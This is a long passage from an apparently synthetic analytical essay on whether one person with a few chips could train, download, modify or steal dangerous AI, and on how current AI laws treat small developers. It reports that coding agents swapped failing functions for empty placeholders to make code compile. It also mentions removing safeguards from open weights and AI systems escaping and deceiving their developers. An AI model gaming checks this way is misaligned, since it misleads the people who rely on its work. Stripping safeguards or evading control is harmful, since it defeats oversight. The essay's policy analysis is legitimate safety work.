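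MIRI's figure also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers match a result that somebody has already achieved. Latecomers know that the result is possible, and they can train on text that a stronger model has written. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older language model, BERT, using 3% of the computing, not counting the computing that went into BERT itself. A lone actor would be a latecomer, so catch-up is the right measure here, which is a reason to take the faster estimates seriously.

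They are statistically shaky, however. MIRI's author grouped models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, picked out those that had reached each score with the least computing so far, and drew a line through them for each group. Some lines rest on very few models. In one band of scores, efficiency appeared to improve 30,000-fold a year, based on less than seven months of data. Without that band, the weighted average would be about 25-fold a year instead of nearly 60-fold. The median across all bands is 16-fold.

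The objection about Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 mattered less. When the author repeated the analysis without those two models, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim that they drove the result. But there are other reasons to think the method overstates catch-up. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Newer reasoning models also shift some computing from training to inference, when they answer questions.

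Ho's 2024 estimate also has problems. It assumes every company has equally good methods at any given moment, which Ho himself calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The 95% confidence interval around the factor of 3 runs from 1.5 to 64, which means a wait of 2 to 21 years. MIRI's figure is inside that interval, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other.

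### A moving frontier

Even if the wait is short, the lone actor ends up with the equivalent of Grok 4, a 2025 model that is not a superintelligence and whose replication wouldn't end the world. Meanwhile, companies are training with far more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training by a factor of 3.5. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In principle, it could do the eight chips' year of work in under three minutes.

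If those trends continued for the 4.8 years that the lone actor needs at 6× a year, a leading company would be using about 2,000 times as much computing as Grok 4 took, and it would have the same improved methods. A single run would cost around $190 billion, so growth may well slow down first, but the lone actor would still be far behind.

How much this lag matters depends on where the danger begins. If a rogue system is dangerous only when it is stronger than everyone else's, someone who is always years behind may never build a dangerous one. If it is dangerous once it passes some fixed level of ability, the lag only delays the problem. Suppose the first company to reach that level needs 10^28 FLOP (an invented figure), which is 100,000 times what eight chips can supply. One person could follow after 10.5 years if the gap shrinks by 3× a year, 6.4 years at 6×, or 2.8 years at 60×. So the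 more computing the first dangerous system takes, the more time everyone else has to prepare before one person can build another.

A lone actor can't expect to overtake the companies by using better methods to make up for a small budget. Epoch AI concluded that even companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing probably can't compete with them. Better methods help the leaders too, partly because the leaders hire researchers away from their rivals. Training on a stronger model's output does favour the poorer company, but the saving is probably several-fold, which is less than the tenfold gap. Companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing still have thousands of times more than eight chips provide.

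### Whether a small budget gets the full gain

Another reason to doubt the shorter waits is that the biggest past improvements favoured whoever had the most chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the older LSTM at the low end of the compute range they tested, and 29 times more efficient nearer the top. If that trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the typical training budget for 2023, an early transformer would be about 350 times more efficient. They estimate that all the innovations they considered together made training 3,360 times more efficient at that scale, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP the gain might be only 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

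At 2.1× a year, a factor of 5,000 takes 11.5 years. In a similar calculation with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought found that efficiency doubled about every 13 months, a rate at which the same factor would take more than 13 years. Nearly all of that progress came from the one-time switch to the transformer.

This is weaker evidence against the eight-chip example than it looks. Eight H100s perform 10^16 FLOP in about three seconds, and in a year they perform nearly eight times Gundlach's 2023 budget. By the standards of these experiments, the lone actor is a large developer and already gets most of the benefit of the transformer. The objection would have to rest on future methods that only pay off at 10^26 FLOP or more, and no one knows how many of those there will be. The numbers also come from a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters,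 and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of the 2023 budget.

Models trained with the same amount of computing have improved in practice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses this and similar comparisons to estimate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho suspects that much of the recent progress comes from better data, which might help a small developer as much as a large one.

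Chips also get cheaper. The performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. Epoch AI found that it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over. A lone actor who spends the same amount on newer chips would wait 5.7 years instead of 7.8 at 3× a year, 3.9 instead of 4.8 at 6×, and 1.9 instead of 2.1 at 60×.

More money shortens the wait further. With $10 million, a person could rent about 560 H100s for a year and get 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventieth of what it took to train Grok 4. Better methods alone would close that gap in 3.9 years if they made training 3× more efficient each year, 2.4 years at 6×, or one year at 60×. Many people have $10 million, so the price of chips mainly stops people of ordinary means. Anyone who rents 560 chips also has to deal with a cloud company, which may ask questions.

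### What people have trained on small budgets

GPT-2 is the best-measured case. The cost fell 600-fold between OpenAI's original and Karpathy's reproduction, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of about 100 for everything else, or 1.9 a year, which almost exactly matches Forethought's 13-month doubling time. If the cost of matching Grok 4 also fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would drop from $490 million to about $100,000 in a little over nine years, around the end of 2034.

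The compute needed to train a model can fall much faster for a while when many people work on the same small problem. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model that matches a small version of GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight H100s, the same hardware as in the example above. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes within a year. Part of that gain probably came because nobody had tried hard to optimise the starting point. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach also warns that the contest suffers from benchmark hacking and can't capture improvements that depend on scale.

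Small teams have also done well outside language models. Epoch AI cites a group of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked.

All these people were following somebody else's work, so they knew the result was possible, and in GPT-2's case they had the recipe. They could therefore skip most of the experiments that take up the bulk of a leading company's research computing. A lone actor trying to build the first superintelligence would have to pay for those experiments as well as the final training run.

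## Starting from models that others have trained

A lone actor can avoid almost the whole cost of training by starting from a model that somebody else has paid to train. Repeating Grok 4's training run on eight H100s would take 5,000 years, but a model as good as Grok 4 has been free to download since January 2026. That model is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a difference within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4.

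Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/86 of what xAI used. Eight H100s would still take nearly 60 years to do that much computation. A lone actor benefits from Moonshot's efficiency only because Moonshot published the resulting model.

### Running a model compared with training it

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (chips such as the H100), but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Training takes so many because the developer has to process trillions of tokens within a few months. Someone who only wants answers from the model can process a few tokens at a time, and mostly needs enough memory to hold the weights.

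The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model, and two standard eight-chip servers would leave some memory for running it. Renting both servers costs $30 to $35 an hour at the prices Epoch AI used for Grok 4. Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

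A lone actor who downloads a model gets all of its ability but can't get nearly as much work out of it as a large company can. A few chips can serve several users or agents at once, while a large company can run the same model on many thousands of chips. This difference in scale is a serious handicap for the lone actor in scenarios like Byrnes's, where much of the danger comes from running many fast copies.

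### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, its researchers took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. Their standard for catching up was generous, since an open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of the simulated re-scorings used to represent uncertainty. If its best-estimate score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI had found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

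The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't release some of their best ones, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public results.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag in hacking, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models in 2025, so the gap had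 narrowed. It cautions that the results don't apply to abilities other than hacking, and that they can't be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

Evidence since then suggests that the gap has stopped narrowing, at least for now. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That judgment is consistent with a lag of four to seven months, because the leading models can improve a lot in that time.

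Paying another company to run an open model is also cheap. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either of the two Claude models.

### Adapting, distilling and stealing models

A modifier may want to change how a model behaves or to make it more able, and changing its behaviour is far cheaper. Suppose that a downloaded model uses 30 billion parameters on each token, and that someone trains it further on a billion tokens of new examples, roughly 750 million words. The rule for training FLOP gives

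6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

Eight H100s can do that in about 16 hours, for roughly $250. A very large model would need more than eight chips to fit in memory during training, but the larger group of chips would finish sooner, so the total cost wouldn't change much. AISI points out that people who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

There is less evidence about making a model more capable. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". So a developer can improve a published model considerably without repeating the most expensive stage of training. But Z.ai has its own engineers and chips, and the practice tasks used in post-training are among the things leading companies spend billions of dollars on. Nobody seems to have shown that one person can do the same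 on a personal budget.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. DistilBERT was trained this way. A lone actor could try it with a closed model, but would need an account with the company that runs it, and many suspicious requests might attract attention. The method is also limited because the new model can learn only from the stronger one's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in hacking. This would make sense if closed models' answers to customers rarely include advanced attacks, since there would be little to copy.

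Theft has no such limit, because the thief gets the model itself. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Barnett adds that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and that a developer could extract the weights far more easily than an outsider could. An amateur is unlikely to break into a well-guarded company, but could download the weights if a more skilled thief or a careless insider put them online. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. If a current frontier model leaked in the same way, the lag would immediately drop to zero.

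Barnett concludes that governments which want to restrain dangerous AI should stop people from training it. Once a model is trained, they would have to monitor every cluster large enough to run it, including small ones, and no developer could prove that it had deleted every copy. The conclusion is unsurprising because Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but the difference in hardware doesn't depend on MIRI's views.

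### One engineer with 64 agents

A downloaded model has only the abilities its makers gave it. Improving it takes research, which laboratories do with large staffs. Some people expect that a person working alone could make up for the lack of staff with AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, running programs and searching the web.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, provides an impressive example of one person directing AI agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which would make him and his agents about 33 times as fast.

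He organised up to 64 agents into groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote code, two looked for mistakes in it, and the fourth made the corrections. He showed the reviewers only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume it was wrong. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The result seems to work. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

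Few projects suit agents this well. The program already existed, so the agents only had to reproduce its behaviour, and a test suite with a million checks showed them where they had failed. Although Sumner knew the code better than anyone, he still spent most of the 11 days watching the output and rewriting the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents undid each other's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet available to the public.

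### Where the agents failed

Automated tests can rarely check the results of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and time on rented chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

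They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. But they dropped the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and one agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five hours. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, complained that it concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that type could work.

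More time or money probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A separate AI reviewer criticised draft after draft, never recommended acceptance, and warned the agents about many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a different approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults, so they aren't peculiar to Claude. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. That didn't happen,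 and the lack of research judgment could prove temporary too.

Other evidence looks better for the agents, but less of it concerns open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks that a program can score, such as training models about as good as GPT-2. Some AI-written papers have also passed peer review, including one from the company Intology at a major conference in 2025. Acceptances are weak evidence, though, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Peer review is also quite random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

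The laboratories make larger claims. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Anthropic published a post in June titled "When AI Builds Itself". Outsiders have no good way to check these companies' reports about their own products. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the model doesn't mention the help with post-training. Even if the claims are accurate, they describe agents that worked alongside expert staff and used a company's chips.

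One person with agents may soon be able to do a laboratory's engineering work at a low price. The agents in the experiment used between $1,000 and $1,300 worth of the model in six days, while a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $5,800 in that time. But the person would still need chips to run experiments, which take up most of a company's research computing. A lone actor with eight H100s and a hundred agents would have far more ideas than they could test on those chips.

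How much agents help also depends on what the person is trying to do. Someone reproducing a published result has a score to aim for, which makes the work more like the Bun port. A discovery like the one Byrnes expects would require knowing when an approach is hopeless and when a test failed only because it was badly designed, which is what these agents did worst. For now, then, agents help someone modifying an existing model more than someone trying to make a discovery alone. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on a fixed measure. If it is mostly steady improvement, agents could take a small group much further than the two rejected papers suggest.

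### Whether a follower can still be dangerous

Critics reply that someone who builds on published models will always be behind the companies that make them. The evidence mostly supports this, and a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compares models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scores 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag will mean an even larger difference. Companies and governments with the better models could also use that time to prepare.

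But staying behind doesn't help if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. In the earlier example, one person training from scratch could reach that level 2.8 to 10.5 years after the first company. Someone who downloads a model could follow in four to seven months, if open models reached that level as quickly as they have reached earlier ones. The model wouldn't have to be dangerous as released. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, or use it to build another model that would.

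Both sides make assumptions about which models companies will publish. A developer that recognised the danger could keep the weights private, and a lone actor would then have to wait years again, unless someone stole the weights. But Barnett warns that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model is that dangerous, so a company might publish one in good faith. Open models also let people keep their data private and study how the models work, and a company that sees no clear danger has little reason to give up those benefits.

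A single release would also be enough. If ten companies could each train such a model, and each independently had a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one published it would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance would be lower if a warning from one company persuaded the others to hold back.

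## What the law requires of a single developer

A person with eight H100s can start training an AI system in California, New York or the European Union without permission. Most duties in the new AI laws begin above a compute threshold that one server won't reach. At 10^23 FLOP a year, eight chips would need 100 years to reach the EU's main threshold and 1,000 years to reach the one that American states use.

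### The European and American statutes

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the most concrete threshold regime at present. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the European Commission's guidelines, lighter duties, mostly paperwork, start at about 10^23 FLOP, a level that a hobbyist could just about reach given enough time.

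The Act also has exemptions that suit someone working alone. It doesn't apply to models made solely for scientific research, or to most research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have the duties of professional users, though this wouldn't excuse someone who released their own model. A person who trained a model at home and never offered it to anyone would probably have no duties under the Act. Lawyers could dispute that, because a study Ansari cites finds that the Act covers systems a developer uses only internally, with narrow exceptions. The physicist Aguirre (2025) complains in *Keep the Future Human* that the Act restricts the deployment of superintelligence in the EU but does nothing to prevent anyone from developing it.

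California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest law of its kind in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It covers any "person" who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intended to be that large. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, lists the duties. Every such developer must publish a short report when releasing the model, must not mislead people about catastrophic risks, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Act's civil penalties of up to $1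 million per violation apply only to these large developers.

A rich person who privately trained a model above the threshold would therefore have few obligations under California's law, unless they controlled a company with that much revenue. The release report isn't due until the developer makes the model available to somebody else. The legislature kept its requirements for small developers light to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. But it acknowledged in the law's text that such companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that California may then need another law.

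New York's law is very similar to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended bill expressly covers individuals and groups of people acting in concert. It keeps the threshold of 10^26, allows 72 hours to report an incident, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. The penalties again apply only to large developers. An earlier version would have been slightly more relevant to a lone actor because it used a compute-based test for large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Under the revenue test, a wealthy person with no revenue can't be a large developer, however much computing they buy.

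Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies one major addition, a yearly independent audit that starts in 2028 and applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

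Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026, Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to a single national standard, wouldn't help with lone actors either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. The bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that it wouldn't override stronger state laws.

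The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Nobody has asked solo developers to sign the accord, and they have no internal team or board to provide the second and fourth layers.

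### A hobbyist, a start-up and a large laboratory

Suppose three developers each train a model and release it in the EU and all three states in 2028. A hobbyist with eight H100s and no revenue uses 10^23 FLOP. A start-up with $20 million in revenue uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at Grok 4's price per operation. A large laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

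| Duty | Hobbyist | Start-up | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU paperwork for general-purpose models | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short public report on release (three states) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents (three states) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework (three states) | No | No | Yes |
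| Yearly independent audit (Illinois) | No | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties under the California and New York acts | No | No | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | Only if it signs |

Someone who modifies an existing model would have about as few legal duties as the hobbyist. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only after using roughly a third as much computing as the original training. The further training in the earlier example took 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. California's law is less clear, because it counts the computing used in the original training towards the modified model's total. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, so someone who downloads a model and modifies it seems to be outside the law.

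### How well the thresholds follow the danger

The thresholds make sense if dangerous ability requires a great deal of training compute. Kimi K2.5, the open model that matched Grok 4, suggests that this may soon stop being true. By Epoch AI's estimate, its training used a little over half the compute of the EU threshold and about a seventeenth of the American one. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, training that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years and 10^23 in a little over six.

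Some methods get around a training threshold without any general progress. Ansari lists four from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing power for inference. A model that would need 10^26 FLOP of training to answer well on the first attempt might need only 10^24 if it could reason for longer or try each problem many times. Eighty H100s could do that much training in a year for about $1.5 million, but each answer would cost more.

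Byrnes's hypothetical method falls even further below the thresholds. His figure of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP is a 500th of the EU threshold and a 5,000th of the American one. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover anyone who ran two H100s for a year, including many students and small companies, and the authorities would have to find the dangerous project among the harmless ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in the state's law, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

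### Crimes and damages

Older laws apply to everyone, regardless of how much computing power they use. But they mostly concern the harm a person does or intends, so they don't prohibit building a powerful system.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer or to send out code meant to damage one. The maximum sentence is life in prison if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. A malicious builder who released a system to attack computers would probably be guilty. A careless builder whose system attacked computers by itself would be much harder to convict, because the main offences depend on what the person intended or knew. California's legislators seem to have had this gap in mind. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. That definition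 triggers duties for developers but doesn't create a new crime.

Under US weapons law, it is a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to do so, so the police can act before an attack. But a general-purpose AI model isn't a biological agent, even if it could help somebody design one. Fraud law also covers schemes that fail, and it might apply to someone who lied to a cloud company to get access to chips. People would need to tell such lies more often if cloud companies checked their customers' identities, as some people propose.

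Aguirre points out that developers are already liable for damage they cause, so people harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. But the victims usually have to prove fault, which is difficult with a system that nobody fully understands, and a lawsuit can take years. They also can't collect money that the developer doesn't have. Suppose a careless developer owns $500,000 and believes there is one chance in 1,000 that the system will do $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million. But the developer can lose only $500,000, so the expected cost of a lawsuit to the developer is $500, even if the victims are certain to win. A company with billions of dollars has much more reason to be careful.

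### The comparison with home-made pathogens

Some people who want to halt AI development think law and social disapproval could stop a lone actor even if building a superintelligence alone were technically possible. They compare it to starting a pandemic from a garage. That is probably possible in principle, but almost nobody wants to do it, anyone who did would struggle to find help, and it is very hard to do alone. If people working on superintelligence expected their friends and colleagues to shun them, they could hardly discuss their ideas, and progress would be far slower.

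This argument is stronger against Byrnes's scenario than it first appears, because he expects much of the research to happen in public. Universities, journals and funders could make that research much harder without any searches of private homes, and the person who completes the work alone would then have less published research to build on.

Superintelligence, however, doesn't have the reputation of a pandemic. Only an unusually cruel or deluded person would set out to start a pandemic, but someone might build a superintelligence simply because they believe, as many intelligent people do, that it would be wonderful and that the risks are small. Campaigners could change its reputation by explaining the risks and offering researchers other worthwhile projects. The US government is currently helping to make the word respectable. Business Standard reports that an executive order tells federal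 agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

The history of biological weapons is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests. Before Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway, it had tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. The cult had many members and a lot of money, and it didn't need to look for willing helpers outside, but it failed mainly because the work was difficult and its members did it badly. It had also killed people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto almost nine months before the subway attack, yet police raided its headquarters only after the second attack. Technical difficulty therefore did more to protect the public than the law did, and a cheap AI method would remove that protection.

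Nuclear weapons may be a better comparison. Many engineers could probably work out a basic design, but enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce, and governments watch them closely. Those controls work because even a secret project needs the material. If superintelligence requires thousands of advanced chips, governments can control chips in a similar way, and some people propose treaties to limit who owns them. If it needs only a few, governments have no comparable material to control.

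### Deterrence and detection

A penalty deters people who expect to be caught and care what happens to them afterwards. Members of a doomsday cult may not care. Someone who believes a superintelligence will cure all diseases, or make its owner the most powerful person on Earth, may decide the reward is worth almost any sentence. And if the system did take over, there might be no working court to try the case. Raising the penalty from ten years to life would add little deterrence in these cases.

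Careless builders are easier to deter, but a penalty for causing harm suits them badly because they don't expect to cause any. A rule against the activity itself should work better, just as a driver who feels safe at high speed may still slow down for a speed limit. The rule would have to be simple and well known, but a hobbyist who looked up today's AI laws would find that they are written for big companies.

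The police would also have to find the project, and small-scale AI research looks much like any other programming. About four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, university researchers could give an existing model similar abilities for less than $5,000. At around $2 per chip-hour, that buys less than 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is too little to show up in any reporting scheme. Some people who expect superintelligence to be this cheap conclude that preventing it for centuries would require screening what runs on every laptop. They aren't sure that this is possible, or that societies could do it without giving up too much freedom.

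The law can help even if police don't find every project. Anyone who needs collaborators or a rented cluster depends on other people, who might report what they know. But a person who has a few chips at home and tells nobody about their idea leaves police almost no evidence to find.

### Bans defined by their outcome

Legislators could also make it illegal to build a superintelligence. This would cover every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, and developers could not avoid the ban by staying below a threshold. But the offence would be complete only once the system existed. Before then, a prosecutor would have to show that an unfinished program was going to become superintelligent, which its own developer might not know. If the last stage is as short as Byrnes expects, and courts could enforce the ban only after testing the finished system, enforcement would come too late.

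Under current law in California and New York, a loss of control over a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A system that escaped and hid might not count unless it had deceived its developer in a way that sharply increased the risk of catastrophe. This is tolerable in a law meant to gather information about large companies, but it would be a serious defect in one meant to stop a rogue system before it acted.

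The ban would also need a definition of superintelligence. The executive order of September 2026 asked for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. If the government ends up using the term for AI in general, it will be useless for the ban. Aguirre wants prohibitions to be as clear as possible, but admits that people will never all agree on whether a general human-level AI exists.

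A ban on particular activities could apply sooner. Aguirre suggests forbidding systems that replicate and evolve, improve themselves without human help, are designed to escape from an enclosure, or are deliberately deceptive or malicious. Legislators could also punish attempts, as they do with biological weapons, and use a person's messages and purchases as evidence. Such rules could catch a malicious builder who revealed their plans, and a careless one would know where to stop. They would be hard to apply to someone looking for a better learning algorithm, because most of that work is ordinary research until it succeeds.

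### Aguirre's caps and liability

Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes to limit computing directly. No model's output could depend on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, about twice what Grok 4's training took. No system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report anything above 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second. He would enforce the caps mainly through the few companies that make advanced chips, with the help of security features in the chips. He wants the United States and China to agree on the caps first.

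At peak speed, eight H100s reach less than a hundredth of the reporting level and a 12,500th of the cap. A lone actor using them could comply with Aguirre's limits for a lifetime without knowing about them. The caps could still protect against lone actors indirectly, because companies couldn't train larger models for them to steal or download. But the caps would also reduce companies' lead over lone actors, because a fixed cap would limit each model's training to 10,000 times the computing that eight chips provide in a year. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, one person could match the first models trained at the cap after about 8.4 years, or after 5.1 years at a sixfold rate.

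Aguirre writes that cheaper hardware will make the caps harder to maintain, and that better algorithms may make them irrelevant or force governments to lower them. He cites a study which found that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, and says a cap wouldn't be useful for long if the most capable systems improved as fast. He wants the caps mostly to give governments time.

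His second proposal is strict liability for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. A developer would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove it had made a mistake, as is already the case with explosives and some other hazardous materials. Liability would also be joint, so victims could sue any of the responsible parties, who would then divide the cost among themselves. In some cases individuals would be criminally liable, and judges could order dangerous training to stop.

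Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but it doesn't give a lone actor any more money to pay them. Joint liability could do more, because if someone modified a downloaded model and caused a disaster with it, victims might be able to sue the company that published it. The company would have to consider that before releasing the weights. Aguirre wouldn't exempt open-weight models from safety rules, and he thinks regulators should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. But companies might then stop publishing useful models that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

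Under the proposal, developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it uses little computing power. The last exemption makes sense only if small systems are safe. If Byrnes is right, a superintelligence running on one gaming chip could qualify, so a court would also need to consider what the system could do.

Aguirre doesn't think liability can ultimately prevent large-scale harm. He wants regulators to license advanced systems and require approval before anyone develops the most capable ones. That would solve the timing problem for developers who apply. But a lone actor could ignore the requirement or, as Aguirre says of any purely local ban, get around it by moving elsewhere.

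## Identity checks on customers who rent computing or use AI models

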